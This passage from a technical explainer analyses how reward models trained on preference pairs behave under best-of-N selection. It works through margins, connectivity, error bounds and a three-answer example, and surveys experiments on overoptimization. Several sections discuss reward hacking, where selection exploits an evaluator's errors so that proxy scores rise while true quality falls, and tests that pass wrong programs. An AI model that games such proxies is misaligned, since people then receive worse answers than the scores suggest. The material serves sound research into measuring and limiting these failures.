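The margin of b over a is log(1.701/0.702), or about 0.89, at N = 2 and about 3.63 at N = 8. Counting the pairs gives the same result. At N = 2, a training pair has b chosen and a rejected with probability 0.356, and the reverse with probability 0.147, so b wins 71% of their comparisons. At N = 8, b wins 97%. The labeller makes no mistake when a wins, because the rejected b was never in the pool the labeller saw.

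With unlimited data, the scorer also learns that c is bad, since the margin of a over c is 6.6 even at N = 2. But top-p truncation at 0.95 would keep only a and b, leaving c's reward undefined.

True quality affects the margins only through the order of the answers, so the margins don't measure how much better one answer is than another. The margin of b over a would be the same if b's quality were 0.51 instead of 0.8, but it would change if the sampler did. Swapping the probabilities of a and b raises the margin at N = 2 from 0.89 to 1.46. The swap doesn't change the order, and best-of-N selection on a single prompt depends only on the order. But a fixed score threshold would mean something different under each sampler.

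### When the rejected answer comes from the same pool

Developers usually take the rejected answer from the pool that supplied the chosen one. The formula is then no longer exact.

| Construction | Rejected answer | What the scorer learns from unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Best-versus-independent | A separate draw | Exactly log(P_best/p), up to a constant |
| Best-versus-worst-independent | The worst of a separate pool of N | Exactly log(P_best/P_worst), up to a constant |
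| Best-versus-random | A random one of the other N − 1 answers in the pool | No exact formula; approaches best-versus-independent as N grows |
| Best-versus-worst | The worst answer in the pool | No exact formula; approaches best-versus-worst-independent as N grows |

P_worst(y) is the probability that y is the worst of N draws. Both exact formulas preserve the true ranking of answers with non-zero probability.

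When both answers come from one pool, a perfect labeller always chooses the better of the two. In the example, b wins every comparison with a, whatever N is. The loss keeps falling as b's margin over a grows, so no finite margin minimises it, and the figures of 0.89 and 3.63 don't apply. Pukdee and colleagues therefore limit the size of the scores. If the class of scorers is also convex, the mean squared difference between the best-versus-random margins and the best-versus-independent ones is at most a constant divided by N − 1.

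For best-versus-worst, the corresponding bound is a constant times ρ^N, for some ρ below 1. The bound shrinks exponentially as N grows, but this can be slow because ρ can be very close to 1. The proof shows that nearly all the data end up comparing the single best possible answer with the single worst, and its ρ is one minus the probability of the rarer of the two. In the example, ρ is 0.999, so ρ^8 is still about 0.99. For page-long solutions, where any particular answer is extremely improbable, the bound gives no useful information at any practical N.

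The choice of rejected answer also affects how often a rare bad answer gets into the training pairs. About 0.8% of pools of eight contain c. Best-versus-worst always rejects c in these pools, while best-versus-random usually rejects it in only one in seven. Neither construction guarantees that c will appear, and a larger training N doesn't directly prepare the scorer for a larger selection size. The labeller picks training answers by their true quality, but during selection the scorer picks by its own scores, so it can choose an overrated answer that the training pairs never included.

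### Larger margins, fewer kinds of comparison

With limited data, the learned margins differ from their targets. A pair stays in the right order if the error in its margin is smaller than the margin, so larger margins make the ranking easier to learn. In the best-versus-independent case, the margin of y over y′ is N·log(F(y)/F(y′)) plus a term that stays bounded as N grows. For b over a, each additional candidate eventually adds about 0.36 to the margin.

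But a larger N also narrows the range of comparisons, because the best possible answer wins more of the pools and the others appear mostly as rejected answers paired with it. If two poor answers always lose to it, these comparisons don't show which is worse. With sixteen equally likely answers, data that pair the best of N answers with an independently drawn one compare the two worst with each other once in 960 pairs at N = 2, and about once in 250 million at N = 8.

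Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity using a ratio: two scorers' mean squared disagreement about margins on the training pairs, divided by the same quantity on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio for any two scorers under consideration. A value near zero means that two scorers can agree almost completely on the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs.

Statisticians have long treated compared items as points on a graph, with a line between any two that have been compared. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that the maximum-likelihood scores don't exist if no comparison links two groups of items. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) bound the error for each pair by a global term and a term that depends on the "effective resistance" between the two items. Effective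 resistance treats each comparison as an electrical resistor, so many short paths between two items mean low resistance and a small error.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that these results don't carry over directly to reward models, because a single network scores every prompt and answer. Shared features can connect two answers that nobody compared, as long as those features matter in the same way for both. For models that use features, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore defines identifiability relative to both the graph and the features.

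Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and connectivity in a lower bound on accuracy. The bound is the share of test pairs that are well separated in the sampler's ranking, minus an error term proportional to 1/(N² × connectivity). Raising N increases N², which shrinks the error term, but lowers connectivity, which enlarges it. The bound requires that the training sampler can produce both answers in every test pair, so it doesn't cover a test sampler that produces answers the training sampler can't.

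The theorem is useful only as a qualitative guide. Its upper limit on connectivity contains a term that doesn't shrink as N grows, so the evidence that connectivity declines comes partly from the experiments, which measured a decline. The error term also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest score allowed, and that score has to grow with N to accommodate the margins. In the three-answer example, this factor exceeds 10²¹ at N = 8.

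### Experiments on the size of the training pool

The synthetic experiment used sixteen items, each a random vector of 128 numbers, as both prompts and answers. A fixed two-layer network defined the true quality of each answer. Pukdee and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on best-versus-independent pairs, with all sixteen answers equally likely, then tested it on pairs drawn uniformly. Over 20 random seeds, a larger N gave better accuracy when there were few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it was ahead of N = 8 by up to 10%. The uniform test favours a small N because it counts the order of the two worst answers as heavily as the order of the two best, whereas selection depends mostly on the order at the top.

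A more realistic test used prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions, and answers sampled from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Scores from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, were treated as the true quality. The scorer was a linear layer on top of a frozen copy of the Llama model. Larger N again helped when there were few training pairs. With more pairs, N = 2 caught up but never did better. Best-versus-worst beat best-versus-random on small training sets and did about equally well on large ones. Three other generating models gave broadly similar results, with more variation when there were few pairs.

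Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful. In one of their comparisons, a scorer trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The first data set required 32,768 sampled answers and the second 16,384. Finding the best of N answers in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 pairwise judgements, so the first data set needs 30,720 judgements and the second only 8,192. Pukdee and colleagues argue that labelling with a large N can still take little effort because a tournament needs at most log₂N comparisons, but log₂N is the number of rounds. The larger N saves labelling effort only if an annotator can pick the best of sixteen answers with less work than four pairwise choices. That is plausible for images, which are their own example, but much less so for long proofs.

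*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also found limits to large pools when training with direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself instead of a separate scorer. The experiments drew between 5 and 200 answers per prompt at temperature 0.8, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Larger pools brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made the results worse. With 200 answers per prompt, using an answer about two standard deviations below the mean score as the rejected one worked better than using the worst. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing such an answer with one two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.18% on a standard benchmark, about three percentage points above the usual best-and-worst method.

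Pairs that were too close also did badly. The win rate was 34.63% when the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean and the chosen answer was two above it. Xiao and colleagues eventually paired the best of all n answers, as the chosen one, with the worst of only five, as the rejected one. Performance then improved with n, up to a point. This fits the idea that a wide margin isn't enough if the pairs are all of one extreme kind, although they didn't measure connectivity.

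### Which answers the sampler puts in between

The margin formula also implies that, at a fixed N, the margin of y over y′ grows faster when the sampler is more likely to produce an answer better than y′ but no better than y. Pukdee and colleagues call this probability, F(y) − F(y′), the "between mass".

The same probability mass between two answers adds less to the margin near the top of the ranking, because the formula uses the ratio of their F values. Going from F = 0.1 to F = 0.2 adds log 2, or 0.69, to the margin for each unit of N, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. Data that pair the best answer with an independently drawn one are therefore weakest at separating good answers from very good ones. Using the worst answer from a separate pool as the rejected answer adds a second term, which raises both figures to about 0.81 when each answer is improbable.

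To test the principle, the researchers made answers in one 30-percentile band of reward scores more or less common in the sampler's output. They then built 512 best-versus-random pairs with N = 4 and averaged each result over ten seeds. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about harmful answers, accuracy improved most when they added answers around the 15th percentile and fell substantially when they added answers around the 85th. This agrees with the prediction that mediocre answers help a scorer separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. On UltraFeedback, adding answers in the middle and upper bands lowered accuracy and removing them raised it, which they attribute to a more even spread of quality.

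The result for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is harder to interpret. Removing answers from the middle of the range helped, and adding high-scoring ones hurt. The sampler already produced mostly strong answers, with scores around 25, while the wrong answers in the test pairs averaged about 15, so its "middle" answers were too good to lie between right and wrong. That explanation is reasonable, but it requires knowing the score distributions, and a developer who simply added mid-ranking answers would have done the opposite of what helped. The test also kept only pairs in which the reward model scored the correct answer at least two points above the wrong one, so it left out convincing wrong answers that the model scored above the correct ones.

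In the earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues compared training sets from different sources. They trained the same kind of linear scorer on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested all four scorers on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
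| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but did better than both safety-oriented sets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose comparisons had less in common with the test. Connectivity didn't predict the whole order, since PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity and still did slightly better than HH-RLHF. The four data sets differ in prompts, answers and labellers, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. A developer can still compute connectivity for a planned test sampler without labelling its answers.

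## Why can drawing more candidates break a ranking that held before?

Raising the number of candidates, N, can expose an evaluator's weaknesses even when the model, prompt and temperature stay the same. The set of answers the sampler can produce (its support) doesn't change, so a guarantee that the evaluator ranks all of them correctly would hold at any N. But developers usually have only a guarantee on average error, and a larger pool is more likely to contain answers so rare that they hardly affected that average.

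### How much selection can multiply an error

If a sampler gives an answer with probability p, the chance that the answer appears at least once in N independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is at most Np, and close to Np when Np is small. An answer that comes up on average once in a thousand draws has a 0.4% chance of appearing in a pool of four, 9.5% in a pool of a hundred and 63% in a pool of a thousand.

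Best-of-N can only return an answer that is in the pool. Whatever the evaluator, it therefore returns any particular answer with probability at most Np, which is N times the probability of getting that answer in a single draw. Let p_N(y) be the probability that best-of-N returns y, and let e(y) be the squared error of the score of y. The change-of-measure identity then gives

E_{p_N}[e] = Σ p(y) · (p_N(y)/p(y)) · e(y) ≤ N · E_p[e].

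The mean squared error on answers selected from N candidates is at most N times the mean squared error on single draws. With 100 candidates, no density ratio can exceed 100, however long the answers are. This limit is far tighter than the one for a new sampler, where small differences per token gave a 200-token answer a density ratio of about 17,000.

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, and only answers with very high scores come near that limit. If no single answer is very probable and a share u of draws score below an answer y, best-of-N multiplies the probability of y by about N·u^(N−1), because y wins only if the other N − 1 draws all score lower. With N = 100, an answer at the very top of the scores becomes about 100 times as likely, one at the 99th percentile becomes about 37 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile becomes over 300 times less likely. Answers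 that the evaluator badly overrates tend to score near the top, so best-of-N makes the most harmful errors more likely.

### The three-answer case

In the earlier example, the sampler produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001. Their true qualities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0. The evaluator scores a and b correctly but gives c a score of 1.0. Best-of-N returns a only if every draw is a, which has probability 0.7^N. It returns c whenever c appears, and b in all other cases. The expected true quality is therefore 0.8 × 0.999^N − 0.3 × 0.7^N.

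| N | Chance of returning c | Expected true quality | Expected proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| 14 | 1.4% | 0.787 | 0.801 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.724 | 0.819 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.294 | 0.926 |

True quality peaks at 14 draws. From 306 draws onwards, best-of-N does worse than returning a single random draw. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

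Only c has any error, and that error is 1, so the mean squared error after selection equals the chance of returning c. At N = 100 this is 0.095, close to the factor-N limit of 0.001 × N = 0.1. The two are close because the evaluator ranks c, the only answer it scores wrongly, above every other answer.

If the pool contains only a, the next draw may be b, which raises the quality of the selected answer by 0.3. The expected gain from this is about 0.09 × 0.7^N, so it shrinks by 30% with every draw. If the pool doesn't yet contain c, the next draw may be c, which reduces the quality to zero. The expected loss from this is 0.001 times the current expected quality, or about 0.0008 per draw near the peak. The expected gain is larger than the expected loss through the fourteenth draw and smaller afterwards.

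Making c a thousand times rarer moves the peak only from 14 draws to 33, because the gain from extra draws shrinks so fast. But it also makes the decline much slower, so best-of-N stays better than a single draw up to about 300,000 draws. A rare error can therefore be harmless at every selection size a developer is likely to use, even if it would ruin the result with enough draws.

### How the best selection size depends on coverage and error

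Huang and colleagues analyse this trade-off for any base model and any reward model. In their framework, a selection method can use each draw's proxy score and its probability under the base model. They compare the method with a policy π*, which can be any way of answering that one would like to match. The regret is how far the method's expected true quality falls below that of π*.

Whether sampling from the base model can match the comparator depends on the coverage C, the average of π*(y)/p(y) over the comparator's answers. If the comparator always answers b in the example, C is 1/0.299, or about 3.3. C would be much larger for a comparator that often gave answers the base model almost never gives.

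Suppose that scores and true qualities lie between 0 and 1, and that ε² is the mean squared error on draws from the base model. Their main theorem then states that, once N is large enough relative to C, the regret is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²).

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term rises with N. By the factor-N argument, the mean squared error on selected answers is at most Nε², so the mean absolute error is at most √(Nε²).

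The proof uses an imaginary selector with access to the comparator, π*. It goes through the draws and accepts each one with probability proportional to π*(y)/p(y), up to a cap, so its answers approximately follow π*. More draws allow a higher cap and a closer match, which explains the first term. On the same pool, best-of-N returns an answer that scores at least as high as the imaginary selector's. The proof then accounts for the difference between score and true quality, both on the imaginary selector's answers and on best-of-N's. The allowance for best-of-N's answers is the term that grows with N.

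If we ignore the logarithm, the two terms are equal when N = (C/ε)^(2/3), and each then equals C^(1/3) · ε^(2/3). In the three-answer example, this gives N ≈ 22, while the true optimum is 14. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be this close to the optimum.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can do this badly. In one of their constructions, which closely resembles the three-answer example, the base model gives a bad answer with probability 1/(2N) for a chosen N, so a pool of N contains it at least 39% of the time. The evaluator gives this answer the top score of 1, but its true quality is lower by √(Nε²), or by 1 if that is smaller. Even a large error on this answer fits within the allowed average because the answer is so rare. With N = 100 and ε² = 0.001, the bad answer has probability 0.005 and its score is too high by 0.32,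 so best-of-N loses at least 0.12 compared with always giving the best answer.

This worst case is constructed separately for each N, so it doesn't show that any given evaluator gets steadily worse as N grows. In the three-answer example, if the evaluator had given c a score of 0.1, selection would have been harmless at every N, even though the score for c would still have been somewhat wrong.

A second lower bound shows that tuning N doesn't fully solve the problem. Whatever N the developer chooses, there is a case with good coverage in which the regret is at least about ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The lowest regret any method can achieve at a fixed level of coverage is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the regret is 0.01 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, before constants.

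The gap closes under a stronger condition called uniform coverage, which limits the largest value of π*(y)/p(y), written C_∞, instead of the average. The first term of the bound then becomes exp(−N/C_∞), which falls much faster than 1/N. About C_∞ · log(1/ε) draws are enough to make the regret proportional to ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the average and the maximum can be equal. If a tenth of the base model's draws are correct, a comparator that gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, makes each one ten times as likely, so C and C_∞ are both 10. When quality is graded, they can differ greatly. In another of the paper's constructions, the answers are numbered, and each is a quarter as likely as the previous one under the base model but half as likely under the comparator. If this pattern continues for 20 answers and the ratio of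 the comparator's probability to the base model's is then held fixed, C is about 7.7 and C_∞ is over a million. Huang and colleagues expect C_∞ to be much larger than C in general, so uniform coverage is a demanding assumption for open-ended tasks.

A large N finds good answers that the base model rarely gives, while a small N keeps the selection close to the common answers on which the evaluator's average error was measured. No single N is best for every prompt. Suppose we change the three-answer example to a harder prompt, where b has a probability of only 0.01 and a has 0.989. The best N is then 141, with an expected quality of 0.63, while 14 draws would give 0.53. Using 141 draws on the original prompt would give 0.69 instead of 0.79. A developer who can't observe true quality can't directly tell the two prompts apart. InferenceTimePessimism, the paper's alternative to best-of-N, uses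 a separate parameter for caution.

### When the evaluator learned from another sampler

In these results, ε² is the reward model's error on answers from the sampler that supplies the candidates. Huang and colleagues take the reward model as given and note that developers can make this error small by training on the base model's own answers. If the training answers came from a different sampler, the training error is the wrong value for ε².

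The effects of changing the sampler and drawing more candidates multiply. If the test sampler makes no answer more than M times as likely as the training sampler did, the mean squared error on answers selected from N candidates is at most N × M times the training error. In the earlier example, the test sampler gave c a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001, so M was 100. Ten draws from it return c 65% of the time, slightly more often than a thousand draws from the training sampler. A number of candidates that was safe before a change of temperature or model may therefore be far too large afterwards.

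### The winner's curse and systematic error

Best-of-N also returns overrated answers when the evaluator's errors are just noise. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. The highest-scoring answer in a pool is probably both good and helped by an error in its favor, so on average its score overstates its quality. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

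The winner's curse doesn't by itself make selection worse. If an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and standard normal, the answer's expected quality is half its score. The highest of N scores averages 1.46 for N = 4, 3.55 for N = 100 and 4.58 for N = 1,000, so the selected answer's expected quality is 0.73, 1.77 and 2.29. Quality therefore rises along with the overstatement. Under these assumptions, a developer can safely draw more answers but shouldn't read the winning score as a forecast of quality.

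The three-answer evaluator instead makes a systematic error. It always overrates the same rare, bad answer, and drawing more candidates makes that answer more likely to appear. Both noise and systematic error widen the gap between score and quality as N grows, so a widening gap alone doesn't show whether quality is falling. Finding out requires measuring the true quality of the selected answers at several values of N.

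Noise can also cause a decline if extreme errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Most of the paper is about training a language model to maximise a reward while penalising it for moving away from its starting point. But it also examines how raising a minimum proxy score affects the expected quality of the answers that meet it. This is similar to increasing N in best-of-N, which usually returns an answer from roughly the top 1/N of scores.

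When error and quality are independent, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality at very high scores falls back to the average of an ordinary draw, so selection gives no benefit. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the score rises.

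Suppose, for example, that correct answers have an average score of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0, with the same noise around both. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, a score of 4 is 33 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one, and higher scores are even stronger evidence. If the density of the noise instead falls off as 1/x³ for large x, a score of 4 is only about 2.4 times as likely for a correct answer. At a score of 10 the ratio is 1.4, and at 100 it is 1.03. Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring candidate, but in this second case a very high score shows only that the error was very large.

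Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 short texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. So did a smaller reward model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to classify. An optimiser searching for high scores found a sequence that Starling scored at 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. But Llama's probability of producing that sequence was about e^−1340, so no pool of practical size would contain it.

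This is moderately good evidence that extreme independent noise isn't the main danger for best-of-N with such models. But 16,000 draws are too few to tell us much about errors that occur once in a million. The experiments also measured the distribution of scores, not of errors, though Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if another heavy tail cancelled them out.

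Systematic errors can make drawing more candidates harmful even when the errors have light tails. In the three-answer example, all scores and qualities lie between 0 and 1, so no error can be extreme, yet true quality falls to 0.294 at a thousand draws and eventually to zero. That is worse than the heavy-tailed case, where quality returns to the level of a single draw. The theorem for light-tailed errors doesn't apply here because it requires errors to be independent of quality, and the evaluator makes its one large error on the worst answer. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice too. This is to be expected for a learned evaluator, since an unfamiliar kind of mistake can lower an answer's quality without lowering its score.

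### What changes when the goal is to win comparisons

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N against the claim that it falls short even when N is well chosen. They argue that expected reward is often the wrong goal. In dialogue or creative writing, people can say which of two answers they prefer, but nobody observes a numerical measure of quality, and it isn't clear that one exists beyond the ranking.

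They replace expected quality with the win rate, the probability that the selected answer is better than a fresh draw from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. They replace squared error with pairwise error, the probability that the evaluator and the true ranking disagree about two random draws. If the draws are tied under either the evaluator or the true ranking but not both, that counts as half a disagreement.

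An evaluator can rank every answer correctly and still have a large squared error. It can also have a small squared error and still order a large share of pairs wrongly, because tiny scoring errors are enough to do this when many answers differ only slightly in quality.

Under the new measures, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the pairwise error δ times N log(1/δ). The second measures how far the comparator is out of reach. It adds up, over all answers, any amount by which the comparator's probability exceeds N/log(1/δ) times the base model's. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound on the regret of every selection method, and the upper bound matches it up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen. The lower bound assumes that no single answer has positive probability, which is roughly true of page-long answers.

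The conclusion differs from that of Huang and colleagues because win rate limits how much a rare answer can matter. An answer better than 99% of draws has a win rate of at least 99%, so a rarer answer can add at most one percentage point, however much better it is. Constructions that make best-of-N look bad by placing large rewards on rare answers therefore have little effect on its win rate. When every answer is either right or wrong, expected quality and win rate are equivalent, and best-of-N was already close to optimal.

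Drawing too many candidates is still harmful under either measure, because the first term grows with N. In the three-answer example, the win rate rises from 50% for a single draw to 73% at N = 4 and peaks at 84% at N = 15. It then falls to 77% at N = 100 and 31% at N = 1,000. Sriraman and Block call this reward hacking, meaning that the selection exploits errors in the score. Their pairwise error, like squared error, is an average over draws from the base model, so changing the sampler affects both in the same way.

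The right measure depends on how bad the worst answers are. Suppose c were dangerous medical advice with a true quality of −1,000 instead of 0. The win rate at N = 15 would still be 84%, because win rate depends only on the order. But the expected quality would be about −14, and the best policy would be to draw a single answer. Win rate is a reasonable goal for choosing the more pleasant of several harmless replies, but a poor one when a rare failure would do serious harm.

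Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that prevents the decline. For a fixed K, it draws N answers, keeps the top N/K by proxy score (rounded up), and returns one of those at random. With K = N this is ordinary best-of-N. With a larger N, it approximates a random draw from the top 1/K of the evaluator's ranking, which makes no answer more than K times as likely as it was under the sampler. The harmful term in the bound becomes K times the pairwise error, which doesn't depend on N. Increasing N only makes the approximation more accurate, with an error of at most about 1/N.

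In the three-answer example with K = 10, ten draws give an expected quality of 0.784. With a thousand draws, the method picks at random from the top hundred, of which on average one is c and nearly all the rest are b. The expected quality is then 0.792, which is well above the 0.294 for ordinary best-of-N with a thousand draws and slightly above the best it achieves at any N.

The developer still has to choose K, with the same trade-off as before. With K = 100, a thousand draws give an expected quality of only 0.72, because c now makes up a tenth of the top ten answers on average. If K is too small, the method misses good answers that are rare. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers don't need the guarantee against decline.

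They extend both results to win rates against a different model, since public benchmarks often compare answers with those of a strong model such as GPT-4. This multiplies the harmful term by L, the largest density ratio between the comparison model and the base model. L can be enormous for long answers, so the extended guarantee may be of little use for such benchmarks.

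## What do experiments find when the number of candidates grows?

The bounds on best-of-N mean that accuracy can keep rising, level off or fall as the number of candidates grows. Experiments have found all three outcomes, sometimes with different evaluators choosing from the same candidates.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the number of candidates grew too large. They fine-tuned a language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from it. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct and trained a verifier on the labels. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on new problems rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search is more likely to find a wrong solution that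 the verifier scores highly.

Measuring such a curve is expensive when human preference defines true quality, because people have to judge the selected answers at every N. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the human with a large reward model and treating its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of language-model answers labelled by the gold model, then used best-of-N to select the answer with the highest proxy score. As N grew, the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward eventually peaked and fell, most clearly for small proxies.

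They fitted the gold reward with the curve d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the distribution of answers away from the sampler's own. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-N is about log N − (N − 1)/N. This distance grows slowly, from 1.9 at N = 100 to 2.4 at N = 1,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 candidates, by this formula the whole gain would be lost at about five million. A test that stops soon after the peak can easily miss the decline. The gold reward is also a learned model, so the set-up can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with the proxies.

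### Selection that stops improving

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They then selected a final answer with either a reward model or majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.50% to 41.41%.

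The full pools contained a correct answer to 126 of the 128 problems. The selector chose a correct answer on 53 of those and a wrong one on the other 73. Brown and colleagues put the start of the plateau at about 100 samples in one summary of their results and at several hundred in another. With 128 problems, the difference between those two points is hard to measure.

A selector with no systematic error can produce a curve this flat, because the problems that enter the covered set late are those the model rarely solves. Suppose the model solves one such problem once in a thousand attempts, so a pool of 10,000 holds about ten correct solutions and 9,990 wrong ones. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for wrong solutions and 2 for correct ones. Given one correct and one wrong solution, this evaluator would score the correct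 one higher 92% of the time. But the best of the ten correct solutions would score about 3.5 on average and the best of the 9,990 wrong ones about 3.9, so the evaluator would usually select a wrong solution. With a million draws, these averages become 5.2 and 4.9, and it would select a correct solution more often than not. Accuracy on this problem therefore rises with N, but too slowly to matter at any practical N.

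Brown and colleagues found that when a program can check the answers, higher coverage directly improves performance. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, according to each project's own tests.

### What a decline implies that a plateau does not

If best-of-N accuracy declines as N grows, the share of correct answers must fall somewhere as the proxy score rises. Levelling off doesn't imply this. If all the answers a sampler could give to a prompt are ranked by proxy score, and g(u) is the share of correct answers at quantile u, then best-of-N accuracy is the average of g(u) weighted by N·u^(N−1), the factor derived earlier. As N grows, the weight moves towards the top of the ranking, so accuracy can't fall if g never falls as u rises.

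A plateau therefore requires only that g is flat near the top, where a higher score no longer helps predict whether an answer is right. For accuracy to decline, g must fall there, so that among the highest-scoring answers, those with higher scores are *less* likely to be right. The same holds for accuracy averaged over many prompts, with g averaged in the same way.

Two made-up evaluators show how large N must be to tell these cases apart. For both, 30% of the answers scoring below the 90th percentile are correct. For evaluator A, 60% of the answers above it are correct. Evaluator B is the same, except that only 20% of the answers in its top 0.1% are correct.

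| N | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 16 | 54.4% | 53.8% |
| 128 | 60.0% | 55.2% |
| 8,192 | 60.0% | 20.0% |

At N = 16, no ordinary benchmark is large enough to distinguish the two evaluators. At N = 8,192, evaluator B does worse than a single random draw. The last three values of N are the largest pool sizes in three of the experiments below, so published results may disagree partly because researchers stopped increasing N at different points.

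### Four reward models on the same candidates

Huang and colleagues tested the largest of these pools. They used four language models as generators (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini) and four open reward models as evaluators, though they didn't run every generator on every task. For each prompt they generated about 20,000 answers, then repeatedly drew smaller pools from those answers to estimate accuracy at each N.

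On GSM8K with OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, accuracy first improved with N and then fell. The selected answers' proxy scores continued to rise, as in the three-answer example. The other reward models did better on the same task. With Phi-3-Mini as the generator and N = 8,192, best-of-N changed accuracy by the following percentages, relative to a single draw:

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
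|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 ± 1.1 | −5.6 ± 5.5 | +3.3 ± 4.0 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +7.6 ± 6.1 | +15.4 ± 4.3 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +25.4 ± 6.1 | +41.7 ± 4.4 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +16.2 ± 6.4 | +21.7 ± 4.2 |

Within each column, the generator, prompts and N are the same, so the differences come from the evaluator. This is strong evidence against a general rule that 8,192 candidates are too many. An N that is safe for one reward model can be harmful for another, even when both rank the same answers.

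Reward model size doesn't fully explain the differences, since LLAMA-RM did about twice as well as the larger ARMO-RM on MATH, though slightly worse on GSM8K. OASST isn't harmful everywhere, as it had a small gain on MATH, within the margin of error. The table also doesn't show whether the successful reward models had peaked at a smaller N, because a model with a 12% gain at 8,192 candidates could have had a larger gain at 500.

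Sampling adds some uncertainty at the largest N. When pools of 8,192 answers come from a stock of 20,000, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt appears in at least a third of them. The result for any one prompt therefore depends on a few answers, and the estimate is reliable only as an average over many prompts.

### Tests that let wrong programs through

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied unit tests as evaluators, which pass or fail each program without ranking it. A model writes programs until one passes the tests, and the system returns that program. The tests were the original ones from two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. To measure true correctness, the researchers used extended versions of these benchmarks, which have many more tests. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones is a false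 positive.

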